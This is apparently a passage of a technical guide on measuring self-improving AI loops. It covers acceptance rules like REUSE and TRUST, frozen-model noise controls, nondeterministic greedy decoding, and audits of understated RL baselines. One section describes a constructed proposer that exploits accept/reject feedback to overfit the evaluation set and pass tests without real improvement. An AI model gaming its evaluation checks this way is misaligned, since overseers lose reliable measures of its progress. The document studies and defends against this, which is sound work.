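PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance for each candidate separately. Sun and colleagues wanted a guarantee that, with 95 percent probability, every change accepted over the whole run is a real improvement. Their rule, REUSE, combines the sign test with the counting idea behind SparseValidate.

REUSE tests candidates on a fixed evaluation set but tells the proposer only which candidate it accepted, if any. It reports no scores and no results on individual problems. The proposer can learn about the evaluation set only from this history of decisions, so each possible history leads to one definite set of next candidates. REUSE reserves some of its permitted error for every comparison that could arise under any history. In round *t*, after *p* acceptances and with *K* candidates per round, the permitted error for one comparison is

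*δ* = *α* × *w*ₜ × *v*ₚ / [C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1)]

C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had an acceptance. The factor *K*^*p* counts the possible combinations of winning candidates in those rounds, and another factor of *K* counts the candidates in the current round. The weights *w*ₜ = 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)] and *v*ₚ = 1/[(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)] divide the budget over rounds and acceptances so the total never exceeds *α*.

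The requirement tightens quickly. With *α* = 0.05 and eight candidates per round, *δ* is 0.0016 in round 1 and, after three acceptances, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ by round 100. REUSE splits *δ* equally between the sign test and a lower bound for the size of the gain, so a candidate with no losses needs 11 wins in round 1 and 53 in round 100.

The version that Sun and colleagues mainly tested avoids this by rarely using the evaluation set. The proposer improves a draft using a separate development set and submits it only when it looks clearly better on that set. In ten extra runs, REUSE consulted the evaluation set only about four times per run. If a loop submits one candidate at a time, *K* is 1 and *t* counts submissions, so a fourth submission after three acceptances still gets a *δ* of 0.000125.

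In the main trial, a language model with seven billion weights proposed changes to a conventional machine-learning program that predicts forest type from map data. The program learned from 50,000 training examples, and the language model was given the program's scores on 20,000 development examples. The evaluation set had either 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Another 50,000 examples, which none of the rules used, served to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with 30 seeds for each size of evaluation set. The table compares five of the eight rules. "Elite" builds on a version drawn from the four best so far, and the PACE-style rule uses a fixed-sample test at the 5 percent level instead of the betting test.

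| Acceptance rule | False acceptances (2,000 examples) | Final gain in points (2,000 examples) | Final gain in points (10,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best scorer | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Elite | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| PACE-style | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni-style | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

REUSE cut the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7 percent, for Elite, to zero. Keeping the best-scoring program reached the same final gain as REUSE, despite 75 false acceptances. Scores on the reused set overstated that rule's final gain by only 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and 0.15 with 10,000. As with ImageNet, reusing a large test set did little damage to the overall result. The benefit of REUSE in this trial is that an experimenter can trust each step on the curve.

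### Where the guarantees part

ZayxShawn disagrees with Sun and colleagues about whether a candidate can be validly tested on problems that helped to shape it. The PACE guarantee requires that a candidate that is no better be no more likely to win than to lose on each discordant problem. ZayxShawn acknowledges that reusing the development set to generate candidates falls outside the theorem and treats it as "an empirical matter". Sun and colleagues reply that the guarantee then fails exactly where a self-improving loop needs it. In the timetable example, the candidate is likely to win on the problem it was written to fix, so the bet on that problem isn't fair.

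Hiding the scores doesn't fully solve this, because the decisions also reveal information. Sun and colleagues prove it with an artificial proposer that receives only acceptances and rejections. It gives each candidate a different quirk that doesn't affect true performance, plus a small real improvement where the test requires one. An acceptance shows that the quirk happened to suit the evaluation set. After enough acceptances, the proposer combines the successful quirks into one candidate that passes the test but is no better than the current version, much as the 500 random attributes did when their votes were combined. To prevent this, a rule of the kind they analyse must require stronger evidence as acceptances accumulate.

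Sun and colleagues are right that a guarantee for each candidate does not extend to a run in which candidates depend on earlier results, but their trial gives less reason to worry in practice. The PACE-style rule had access to full scores on the evaluation set for 200 rounds, and only 2 percent of its acceptances were false. At that rate, 97 acceptances would include no false ones about one time in eight, so the absence of false acceptances under REUSE doesn't clearly show a difference between the two rules. No language model in either paper was trying to exploit the test set, and a more capable proposer with detailed feedback might cause more false acceptances.

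### What strictness costs

A rule can avoid false acceptances by accepting nothing. The Bonferroni-style rule came close to doing that in the trial with 2,000 test examples, averaging 1.3 acceptances per run and achieving a third of the gain of the other rules in the table. With 10,000 examples its gain nearly matched theirs, so how much strictness reduces the gain depends heavily on the size of the test set.

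REUSE appears to avoid this penalty mostly because its drafts save up small improvements until they make one large, easily detected change. This seems to matter more than how the rule divides its error budget. When Sun and colleagues ran a version of REUSE that consulted the evaluation set in every round, it accepted 1.0 changes per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000, fewer than the Bonferroni-style rule's 1.3 and 6.5. Drafting also requires a good development set, and theirs had 20,000 examples.

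The PACE rule also misses gains. Eight wins without a loss on 40 problems is a 20-point gain, so PACE can't accept a candidate with a smaller observed gain if each comparison uses each problem once. ZayxShawn also planted a milder harmful instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points. PACE gained 14 points on average. The simple rule gained all 18, but 17 percent of the edits it accepted were harmful.

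*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a rule, TRUST, that limits, over the whole run, the expected share of accepted changes that cause a serious loss. Because the limit is on a share, each acceptance leaves room for more error, and later tests can be more lenient, whereas REUSE becomes stricter after each acceptance. TRUST also lets a language model choose how much of the remaining error budget to use on the next test, based on the candidate and the history. The guarantee holds even if the model's choices are poor.

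The guarantee is loose at the settings used in their experiments, since on average up to 30 percent of accepted changes may still lower performance by 10 points or more. It also assumes that reusing problems inflates scores by at most 2 points. TRUST raises the required score on reused problems to allow for this, but Gao and colleagues chose the 2-point limit themselves and offer no way to estimate it from data. If the true inflation is larger, the guarantee no longer applies.

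In practice, TRUST did much better than its guarantee. Gao and colleagues tested it on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two language models, 30 rounds and five seeds. They applied the rules to 200 validation problems to choose changes, and measured the results on 300 separate problems.

| Acceptance rule | Average final gain (points) | Accepted changes that were no improvement | Real improvements accepted (range over six settings) |
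|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it if the score rose | 23.6 | 46% | 38–60% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1% | 4–16% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 3% | 11–21% |

Two stricter rules, which limit the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run, accepted almost nothing. One made no acceptances and the other made three.

TRUST gained more than PACE in all six settings, though often by less than the variation between seeds. The table's last column is more surprising, because TRUST and PACE rejected most of the real improvements and still ended up close to the simple rule or ahead of it. Large improvements are the easiest to detect, and the simple rule lost some of its gains by accepting harmful changes. In the worst setting, it fell by an average of 8.5 points from an earlier peak. A strict rule suits a researcher who expects a few large improvements, but one who expects many small ones needs a larger development set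 or has to combine them before testing.

### Training problems, a development set and a sealed test

An acceptance rule makes a loop's decisions more reliable, but the score used to make those decisions still isn't a fair measure of the result. Using one set of problems for deciding and another for measuring resolves the conflict between comparability and overfitting.

The word-problem experiment already separates its training problems, development set and held-out problems. If the loop has an acceptance rule, it helps to split the development set in two, as Sun and colleagues did. The proposer then sees detailed results on one part and only the acceptance decisions from the other.

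A researcher can plot test scores across rounds and still keep the held-out problems sealed until the end. She can save every version, or its answers to the sealed problems, and grade them all after the last round. Every version is then tested on the same problems, and none has adapted to them. She also has to decide in advance which version counts as the result, such as the last one or the one with the best development score. If she chose the version with the highest score on the sealed problems, she would be using them as another development set.

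Her split of 700 word problems into 500, 100 and 100 is workable, but the sealed part is small. With ten answers per problem and the same assumptions as before, the sealed part can reliably detect a gain of about 6 points. Three other projects each reserved more problems for measuring the results than for accepting changes: 120 against 40 for ZayxShawn, 300 against 200 for Gao and colleagues, and 50,000 against 2,000 or 10,000 for Sun and colleagues.

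A sealed test serves for one experiment. If a researcher looks at the result, changes the method and runs the loop again, the old test has influenced her choice and she needs new problems. A preregistered series, discussed later, replaced a reused exam with a fresh one. She should also score iteration zero on the new problems, because a model's score can change even when the new test comes from the same source as the old one. The model that scored best on the original ImageNet images scored 10.7 points lower on new images from the same source.

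## Experiments on models that never trained: measuring the noise at iteration zero

Formulas for standard errors depend on assumptions such as that repeated answers are independent and that the software runs the model the same way each time. A frozen control, an untrained copy of the model, tests those assumptions. The copy learns nothing, so any change in its results is measurement error. A statistic's value on the copy is its *measured null*, and a trained model has to beat that value, not zero, before the experimenter can claim learning.

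Xu and colleagues built their study around this control. They tracked which individual problems a model starts or stops solving during self-training, because a steady average can hide large changes in both directions. Noise affects these counts much more than it affects averages.

### The arms, the test sets and the ledger

The model was Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's open model with eight billion weights. In each of three training rounds, an arm drew 256 problems from a stream, kept at most one solution per problem, and trained a small block of added weights on those solutions.

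The arms differed in how they got their solutions. The STaR arm kept the model's own solutions when they matched the answer key, and the majority-vote arm kept those that agreed with the most common of eight answers. A reinforcement-learning arm rewarded answers that matched the same vote, as TTRL does. The distillation arm trained on correct solutions from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. This arm, which isn't self-training, served as a positive control, a treatment that should produce a visible effect if the measurements work.

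Xu and colleagues first followed TTRL's protocol and trained the majority-vote arm on the 60 AIME test problems themselves, where it kept about 50 solutions per round. Distillation used a separate stream and kept about 247, so any difference between the two arms could have come from distillation having five times as much data. The researchers therefore reran all the arms on one shared stream, where majority voting kept 246 to 254 solutions per round and distillation kept 246 to 249. STaR kept fewer, 205 to 220, because fewer solutions match the answer key than match the majority vote.

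They used three test sets, because a model can only lose problems that it already solves and can only newly reach problems that it doesn't:

- 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, on which the untrained model's average solve rate was just under 18 percent
- 200 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems that the model mostly solved already
- 1,163 mid-difficulty problems, picked from about 11,000 because the model had solved roughly half of its eight attempts at each

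They measured the last set again from scratch before training, so lucky or unlucky screening results didn't enter the baseline.

At iteration zero and after every round, the model gave 128 sampled answers to each problem, plus one *greedy* answer, for which it always picks its highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word). From the 128 answers, Xu and colleagues kept a ledger that marks each problem as solved or unsolved. The two thresholds are

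1/2 ± 2√(1/(4 × 128)), or about 0.59 and 0.41

A problem counts as solved when its solve rate reaches the upper threshold and as unsolved when the rate falls below the lower one. Between the two thresholds, it keeps its previous status, so a problem with a rate near 0.5 doesn't keep switching. At iteration zero there is no previous status, so the only threshold is 0.5.

The ledger's main statistic is the number of problems that went from solved to unsolved between the first and last evaluation, divided by the number that went from unsolved to solved. A ratio above 1 means the model lost more problems than it gained.

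### One greedy answer per problem

Many before-and-after comparisons use only the greedy answer. When Xu and colleagues evaluated the frozen model twice in this way on the 200 MATH-500 problems, it appeared to lose 9 problems and gain 6. In a trained model, this loss-to-gain ratio of 1.5 would look like evidence that training had done harm. The ledger based on 128 answers showed one loss and no gains for the same two evaluations.

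The greedy verdicts were often poor indicators of how well the model could solve a problem. One number-theory problem counted as lost although its solve rate was 89.8 percent both times. An algebra problem counted as gained although its solve rate fell from 13.3 to 2.3 percent. On the 1,163 mid-difficulty problems, where more answers are borderline, 18.9 percent of the greedy verdicts changed, compared with 0.8 percent of the ledger's verdicts.

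### Why the same model gives different greedy answers

Greedy answers involve no random sampling, but they can still vary because computers round the results of additions. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds up an enormous number of terms to score each possible next token. If two tokens have almost the same score, a different order of addition can change which one scores higher, and all the text after that point may differ.

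The order changes because servers process several requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give a different result when the same request is processed in a batch of another size. Fixing the evaluation seed doesn't help, since the seed controls only random sampling. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of the variation users see to unpredictable server load.

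Xu and colleagues tested this explanation on the 200 MATH-500 problems. They ran the frozen model twice with 64 requests in progress at once, and 16 verdicts changed between the two runs. When they sent the requests one at a time, only 4 changed (p = 0.005). Batching was therefore the main cause. The 4 changes that still occurred either had another cause or came from batching that the experimenters couldn't remove, since the model ran on a hosted service that may have combined their requests with other customers'.

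Other software settings have similar effects. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested two implementations of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. Switching between them changed the greedy output on 39 to 55 percent of school mathematics problems, depending on the model. Repeated runs of Qwen3-8B with the same implementation differed on less than 1 percent of problems.

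Verma also turned on a cache that reuses calculations when several prompts begin with the same text. This changed 47 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers, but average accuracy moved by only 0.1 points because 1.5 percent of the problems went from right to wrong and about 1.4 percent went from wrong to right. Such changes mostly cancel in an average, but a problem-by-problem record of greedy answers counts each one as a gain or a loss.

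Engineers can remove most of the variation, but doing so can slow the model down. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy accuracy across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Accuracy varied substantially when the model used a common 16-bit number format and hardly at all with 32-bit numbers. Another remedy is to make every calculation add its terms in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that does this in SGLang, a program that runs language models. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed the fixed order forced a whole batch of 11 through the slower calculations and cut output per second by 56 percent. Greedy evaluation without these remedies remains common, and *How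 Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that test suites still treat its output as fixed by the prompt alone.

Repeatable software wouldn't fix the greedy ledger, though. A frozen model would then give identical answers every time, so its measured null would be zero. But training shifts all of a model's scores slightly even when it teaches nothing useful, and those shifts can change the outcome of the same near-ties that batching does. The control would not measure this noise. It is safer to sample many answers from both the frozen and the trained model, with new evaluation seeds each time.

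### Counting newly reachable problems

A rising solve rate can mean that the model has become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, or that it can now solve problems it couldn't before. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) proposed a statistic for the second case, the *expansion rate*, which is the share of test problems that the original model never solved in a fixed number of attempts but the trained model solved at least once. The paper's own benchmark uses problems that the original model failed in all 1,024 attempts, so every later success counts as expansion.

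Xu and colleagues adapted the statistic to 128 attempts and divided by the number of problems that the original model never solved. They then computed it for two evaluations of the frozen model. The model failed 25 of the 60 AIME problems on every attempt in the first evaluation and solved 7 of those 25 in the second, which gives an expansion rate of 0.280 without any training.

Failing 128 times doesn't show that a problem is out of reach. If the true solve rate is 1 percent, the model has a 28 percent chance of missing every time (0.99¹²⁸) and a 72 percent chance of at least one success in the next 128 attempts. Schröder's test set of programs that the model had failed four times had the same weakness. MATH-Beyond uses more attempts, but the weakness remains for problems with lower solve rates. If the true solve rate is 0.1 percent, an unchanged model has a 36 percent chance of failing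 all 1,024 attempts and a 64 percent chance of at least one success in the next 1,024.

One of the seven problems is to find a probability involving random subsets of the divisors of 2025. The frozen model usually divided by 32,767 instead of 32,768. It used the right number in only one of 128 attempts, and the statistic counted this as a new ability.

All seven problems had exactly one correct answer in the second evaluation, so requiring two lowers the expansion rate to zero for this pair of evaluations, but not for every pair. Xu and colleagues had eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model on these problems, which form 110 ordered before-and-after pairs. Averaged over all 110, the rate with a threshold of two was 0.058 (95 percent interval 0.038 to 0.078). The table also shows two trained arms from the earlier, unmatched comparison.

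| Correct answers required, out of 128 | One frozen pair | 110 frozen pairs | Majority vote, trained on the test questions | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.176 | 0.143 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.455 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.364 |

With a threshold of two, an experimenter who had only the single frozen pair would compare 0.048 with zero and conclude that majority voting had taught the model something new. But in the larger set of frozen pairs, an untrained model also gets about 0.048. The effect of distillation is large enough to stand out at every threshold.

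Calculating the null from the untrained model's solve rates, instead of measuring it, works for some metrics but not others. It works well for the ledger based on 128 answers, where it predicted 3 gains and 4 losses on the mid-difficulty set and the typical frozen comparison showed 4 gains and 3 losses. For the expansion rate with a threshold of two, the calculation gave 0.044, which is too low and would again have made 0.048 look like a gain. The calculation assigns a solve rate of exactly zero to any problem the model has never solved, though the true rate may be slightly higher. It also leaves out any noise in greedy answers, because it treats them as fixed.

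### Testing each problem against pooled baselines

Xu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a statistical test for each problem. They pooled all eleven evaluations of the untrained model into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem, then compared this baseline with the trained model's 128 final attempts using a one-sided Fisher exact test. The test computes the chance that at least as many correct answers as observed would fall among the final 128 attempts if the correct answers were scattered at random over all 1,536.

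For a problem with no correct answers in the baseline and one at the end, that chance is 128/1,536, or 0.083. With two correct answers at the end it is

(128 × 127)/(1,536 × 1,535) = 0.007

so two successes are fairly strong evidence when the baseline is this large. With a single baseline evaluation of 128 attempts, the trained model would need seven.

To correct for running sixty tests, the study uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is at most 0.05 × *k*/60. The study then counts the problems with the *k* smallest p-values as improved, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries among them at or below 5 percent.

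The procedure's cutoff loosens as an arm accumulates real improvements, so a successful arm might get an easier test for its doubtful cases. Xu and colleagues checked this by applying the stricter Bonferroni correction to every arm. With that correction, distillation improved 6 or 7 of the 22 hardest problems in each run, compared with 8 to 11 under the original procedure, and no self-training run improved more than 2.

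They also measured how often the new test gives false detections. They treated each of the eleven baseline evaluations in turn as if it came from the trained model, and none produced a detection. With so few evaluations, the true share containing a false detection could still be as high as 24 percent. For the 660 individual tests, the corresponding limit is about half a percent.

Pooling the evaluations is valid only if their differences come from random sampling. Since the hosted service could have changed over time, Xu and colleagues compared the spread of the eleven results on each problem with the spread that sampling alone would produce. The ratio was 0.97, where 1 means the two spreads are equal.

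### How often to measure iteration zero

The eleven baselines took no extra work, because every run in every arm starts from the same untrained model, which the experimenter has to score anyway. If each run evaluates iteration zero itself instead of copying the first result, an experiment with several arms and runs provides many comparisons between evaluations of the same frozen model. This works only if the settings and test problems are identical. For a memory agent, the equivalent is several passes through the tasks with the memory switched off.

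To find out how many evaluations a reliable null needs, Xu and colleagues recomputed the expansion rate (threshold two) for every subset of their eleven evaluations. With four evaluations, the number that three arms and a frozen control provide, the estimate ranged from 0.022 to 0.098. An experimenter whose estimate fell at the low end could mistake 0.048 for a real effect. With seven evaluations the range was 0.035 to 0.078, and with nine it was 0.043 to 0.066.

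Xu and colleagues take nine evaluations as the point where the estimate settles to within 0.02 of the final value. As general advice, that number is probably too low. Any two subsets of nine from the same eleven evaluations share at least seven, so their results have to be similar, and the uncertainty interval around the final value is also about 0.02 either way. Another benchmark or number of attempts could require more than nine evaluations, but four is clearly too few for this statistic.

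More baselines also make real improvements easier to find. Suppose training raises a problem's solve rate from practically zero to 3 percent. The per-problem test has a 9 percent chance of detecting this with one baseline evaluation and a 90 percent chance with eleven.

Single measurements were misleading in other tests too. Xu and colleagues gave the same saved models 50 mildly harmful requests in each of three runs and counted refusals. After majority-vote training, the refusal rate appeared to fall by 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. The 11.5-point drop was statistically significant, so a researcher who had done only that run could have reported that self-training damages safety. On 200 general-knowledge questions with one greedy answer each, the untrained model's score ranged from 55.0 to 64.5 percent across three repetitions.

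### Matching the number of checkpoints

The usual frozen control has two evaluations, one before and one after, while a model trained for three rounds has four. The two extra evaluations affect the ledger even if the experimenter compares only the first and last statuses.

A problem that starts out as solved and has a true solve rate of 50 percent has about a 2 percent chance of measuring below 0.41 in any later evaluation through sampling luck. It then counts as unsolved until its measured rate reaches 0.59, which is just as unlikely, so the chance of a false loss rises from about 2 percent with one later evaluation to about 6 percent with three.

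On the mid-difficulty set, the two-evaluation control showed 4 gains and 5 losses. Xu and colleagues also arranged the set's five independent evaluations of the untrained model into all 120 possible sequences of four and applied the ledger to each. The medians were 10 gains and 8 losses. The two-evaluation control would therefore have overstated the ratio of the trained arms' gains to noise by a factor of 2.5, and the ratio of their losses to noise by a factor of 1.6.

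Most of the ledger's errors come from problems whose rates start between the two thresholds. If the experimenter leaves a problem undecided until its rate moves outside that range, the frozen model shows no gains or losses, but 325 of the 1,163 problems start out undecided.

### What survived the controls

Distillation improved performance on many more AIME problems than any form of self-training did. The table counts problems that passed the per-problem test. The hardest 22 are the ones the untrained model solved at most 5 times in 1,408 attempts.

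| Arm | Change in average solve rate (points) | Improved problems, of 60 | Improved problems among the hardest 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation (3 runs) | +13.0 to +15.8 | 33–37 | 8–11 |
| Majority vote, fine-tuning (3 runs) | −1.5 to +3.3 | 4–19 | 0–2 |
| STaR (1 run) | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Majority vote, reinforcement learning (1 run) | +1.6 | 12 | 1 |
| Frozen control (11 evaluations) | – | 0 | 0 |

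The figures for reinforcement learning are minimums, because that run was already breaking down and three quarters of its answers hit the length limit.

Distillation might have reached more hard problems simply because it improved the model more overall. Xu and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression, which measures changes in the odds of a correct answer. Compared with STaR, distillation multiplied the odds on the hardest problems by a further factor of 6.8, beyond what its larger overall gain would predict. The other two self-training arms did not differ detectably from STaR. However, STaR also raised the odds on these problems more than on the rest. So the regression supports a difference between distillation and self-training, but not Xu and colleagues' claim that self-training improves easy and hard problems by the same factor.

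None of this settles whether self-training can teach a model to solve something entirely new. Only ten of the 22 hardest problems had no correct answer in the whole baseline. Distillation improved five of those ten in at least one run and self-training improved two, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.35). Xu and colleagues also report that no self-training arm got more than one correct answer in 128 on any of the ten. This conflicts with their own results, which include detections on these problems for STaR and for one majority-vote run, because a detection requires at least two correct answers.

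The evidence that self-training also does damage is stronger. On the mid-difficulty set, STaR gained 149 problems and lost 106, while its average solve rate rose by 5.6 points. Majority voting gained 145 and lost 88. These loss counts are 11 to 13 times the median count for the frozen model with the same number of checkpoints. In 20 comparisons of the frozen model, no problem's solve rate moved by more than 23.4 points, but more than half of the losses in both arms were larger than that.

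In one case the task was to write 199 in binary, which gives 11000111, and subtract the number of zeros from the number of ones. The model got this right in 104 of 128 attempts before training and in 8 after three rounds of majority voting. In a typical wrong answer, it wrote the correct binary number but counted six ones instead of five.

Xu and colleagues deliberately chose problems near the dividing line, where changes are easiest to see, so the number of losses doesn't estimate how much a model forgets in general. The problems were probably also in the model's original training data, so some losses may be disturbed memories rather than failures of reasoning. Xu and colleagues set aside the losses in the distillation arm, whose answers had grown past the length limit, and they don't rank STaR against majority voting, because the ranking changed with the training seed.

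All the trained arms used one model family, and three rounds came to only about 270 update steps. The training stream was also much easier than AIME, so the models got little training on hard problems. Longer training or a harder stream might change self-training's result on AIME.

### What an iteration-zero record should hold

An experimenter can pool baselines or reuse them later only if she knows exactly how she produced them. Verma distinguishes three standards of reproducibility. The strictest requires identical text, the next requires results on individual tasks to agree within a set tolerance, and the loosest requires only that average results agree within their error margins. The loosest standard is enough for comparing solve rates, but even checking that standard requires a record of the conditions of each run.

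Papers often don't name the program that ran the model. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues of papers whose researchers ran language models on their own machines. Only about 36 percent of the papers that released no code named the program. The choice can greatly affect results, since one model's score on a school mathematics test varied by 16.6 points across five programs.

The table combines Verma's recommendations with the records that Xu and colleagues kept.

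| Part of the record | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Counts for each problem | Answers sampled, answers correct, answers cut off by the length limit, tokens generated | Recomputing any statistic, including paired and clustered errors |
| Replicates | A separate set of counts for each evaluation of iteration zero, with its date | Measuring the null and checking whether the evaluations can be pooled |
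| Model | Exact version of the weights and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Confirming that every run started from the same model |
| Problems and prompts | Problem identifiers, order, dataset version, full text of the prompt | Pairing later scores with the right problems and searching for leaks |
| Sampling | Temperature, length limit, stopping rules, evaluation seeds | Scoring later rounds under the same settings |
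| Software and hardware | Program and version, number format, attention implementation, cache and batch settings, processor type and number | Explaining differences between supposedly identical evaluations |
| Grading | Rule for finding the final answer, grader version, treatment of missing answers | Separating changes in the model from changes in marking |
| Raw answers | Complete text of every answer | Grading everything again if the rule turns out to be faulty |

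The raw answers take up a lot of space, about 15 gigabytes for Xu and colleagues, who published the counts for each problem and offer the full text on request. Anyone can recompute their results from the counts. The text is still worth keeping because the grading rule can change a score a lot. Verma graded the same Qwen3-8B solutions with three rules for finding the final answer and got scores between 54.6 and 90.4 percent.

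A grader that is consistently too strict does limited harm to a before-and-after comparison, since it lowers both scores. Random grading errors are worse for a ledger of solved and unsolved problems, because they move problems between the two groups. Xu and colleagues therefore rejected the common shortcut of taking the last number in a response that states no final answer. If the length limit has cut the response off, that number may be any intermediate result. In one of their pilot runs, the shortcut had supplied 78 percent of the graded answers.

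Verma advises creating the record before the model starts, because a record pieced together afterwards may lack the very setting that changed the score.

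## Re-evaluations of published work: starting scores measured under the wrong settings

A frozen control measures how much a starting score varies, but it can't show whether the score is too low. If the prompt or the grader makes the untrained model score below its actual ability, it does so in every run, so even eleven baselines with matching scores will all be too low.

Suppose the model in the word-problem experiment reaches the right answer on 60 of the 100 held-out problems, but the grader counts only boxed answers, in line with the instructions in the prompt. The untrained model boxes three-quarters of its answers, whether or not they are right, and scores 45 percent. Every solution that passes the filter has a box, so self-training teaches the model to box its answers. The score rises to 60 percent although the model solves no more problems than before. A paired test would show 15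 wins and no losses, for a one-sided p-value of 0.00003.

### An audit of seven papers

In 2025 several papers reported that reinforcement learning improved mathematical reasoning with hardly any useful training signal. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on all of MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4, and rewarding any response with a boxed answer, right or wrong, raised it by 13.8.

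Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a smaller model on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail, which raised its score from 36.0 to 72.8 percent. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used no answers and rewarded the model for being confident.

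Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited these three papers and four others in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They compared each reported starting score with the same model's score in Alibaba's releases or in a standardised re-evaluation, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025). In most of the papers, the reported starting score was far too low. The table compares the MATH-500 scores from two of these papers with the re-evaluated starting scores.

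| Training | Reported start | Re-evaluated start | After training | Gain over re-evaluated start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao, 7B model, correct answers rewarded | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 14.2 |
| Shao, 7B model, random rewards | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Shao, 7B model, boxed answers rewarded | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | −1.1 |
| Wang, 1.5B model, one problem | 36.0 | 51.7 | 72.8 | 21.1 |
| Wang, 7B model, one problem | 51.0 | 64.3 | 79.2 | 14.9 |

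After training, the model taught to box its answers scored slightly below the re-evaluated starting score. *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a secondhand summary of the audit by Baobao Algorithm Notes, lists two more such cases. The confidence-trained model of Prabhudesai and colleagues scored below the untrained model on school mathematics once the untrained model used the usual answer format. A model trained with a similar method, INTUITOR, did not beat the untrained model's official score, which is measured with a few worked examples in the prompt.

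The audit is also flawed because it compares a starting score from one evaluation setup with a trained score from another, and a better setup might have raised both. Rescoring the trained models would show whether it does, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained weights and the answers to individual problems.

### What had lowered the scores

Shao and colleagues supply much of the missing evidence themselves. They tested the untrained 7B model with five prompts:

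| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's default | 49.4 | 78.9% |
| A short label, "Math Problem" | 55.8 | 72.1% |
| The prompt from *A Sober Look* | 61.6 | 93.1% |
| The prompt from another training project | 63.2 | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1% |

Changing only the prompt to the one from *A Sober Look* recovers 12 of the 15 missing points. The placeholder text brings the untrained model within 2 points of the model trained on random rewards, although Shao and colleagues found that other irrelevant prompts don't always help. They also trained the model under each prompt, and three prompts with starting scores of 49.4, 55.8 and 63.2 led to similar final scores. In this case, a better prompt mostly raises the starting score, so the audit's subtraction is roughly right.

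The share of readable answers is only part of the explanation. Assuming all unreadable answers were scored as wrong, 63 percent of the readable answers were correct with the default prompt and 82 percent with the placeholder text.

Wang and colleagues, in a later version of their paper, examine how much of their gain was "format correction". The untrained 1.5B model boxed its answer in 59.6 percent of responses. After 60 training steps, it boxed 97.4 percent, and its score had risen from 36.0 to 69.8. The remaining 1,800 steps added about 4 points. When a second language model graded the responses and was told to accept a correct answer anywhere in them, the untrained model still scored only 35.8 percent, so a more lenient parser would not have fixed the starting score. About 40 percent of the untrained model's responses ended in repeated text, which can prevent a model from reaching an answer,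 so "format" here includes finishing the solution.

They also found a smaller mismatch in iteration zero. Their training program saved models in 32-bit format, but they took the starting score from the downloaded 16-bit model. Passing the untrained 1.5B model through the same saving step raised its score from 36.0 to 39.6. An experimenter can avoid this mismatch by saving iteration zero with the training program before scoring it.

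Neither group withdrew its scores. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group maintained that its results hold across prompts. The group revised the paper in February 2026, keeping the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points but adding that gains from random rewards can be large but "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Wang and colleagues accept that much of their gain came from format but argue that the rest did not. They cite a run that used the same problem but rewarded any readable answer, which reached 65.4 percent, 7.4 points below the run that rewarded correct answers.

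### Which gains held under standard settings

Hochlehnert and colleagues could rescore trained models because they chose ones with public weights. They used one evaluation program and one type of processor, a tolerant answer parser, long output limits and the best sampling settings for each model. They averaged over several evaluation seeds. The table lists some of the gains, in points, over each model's starting score.

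| Trained model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 10.0 | −0.9 | 12.2 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 7.3 | 0.1 | 15.1 |
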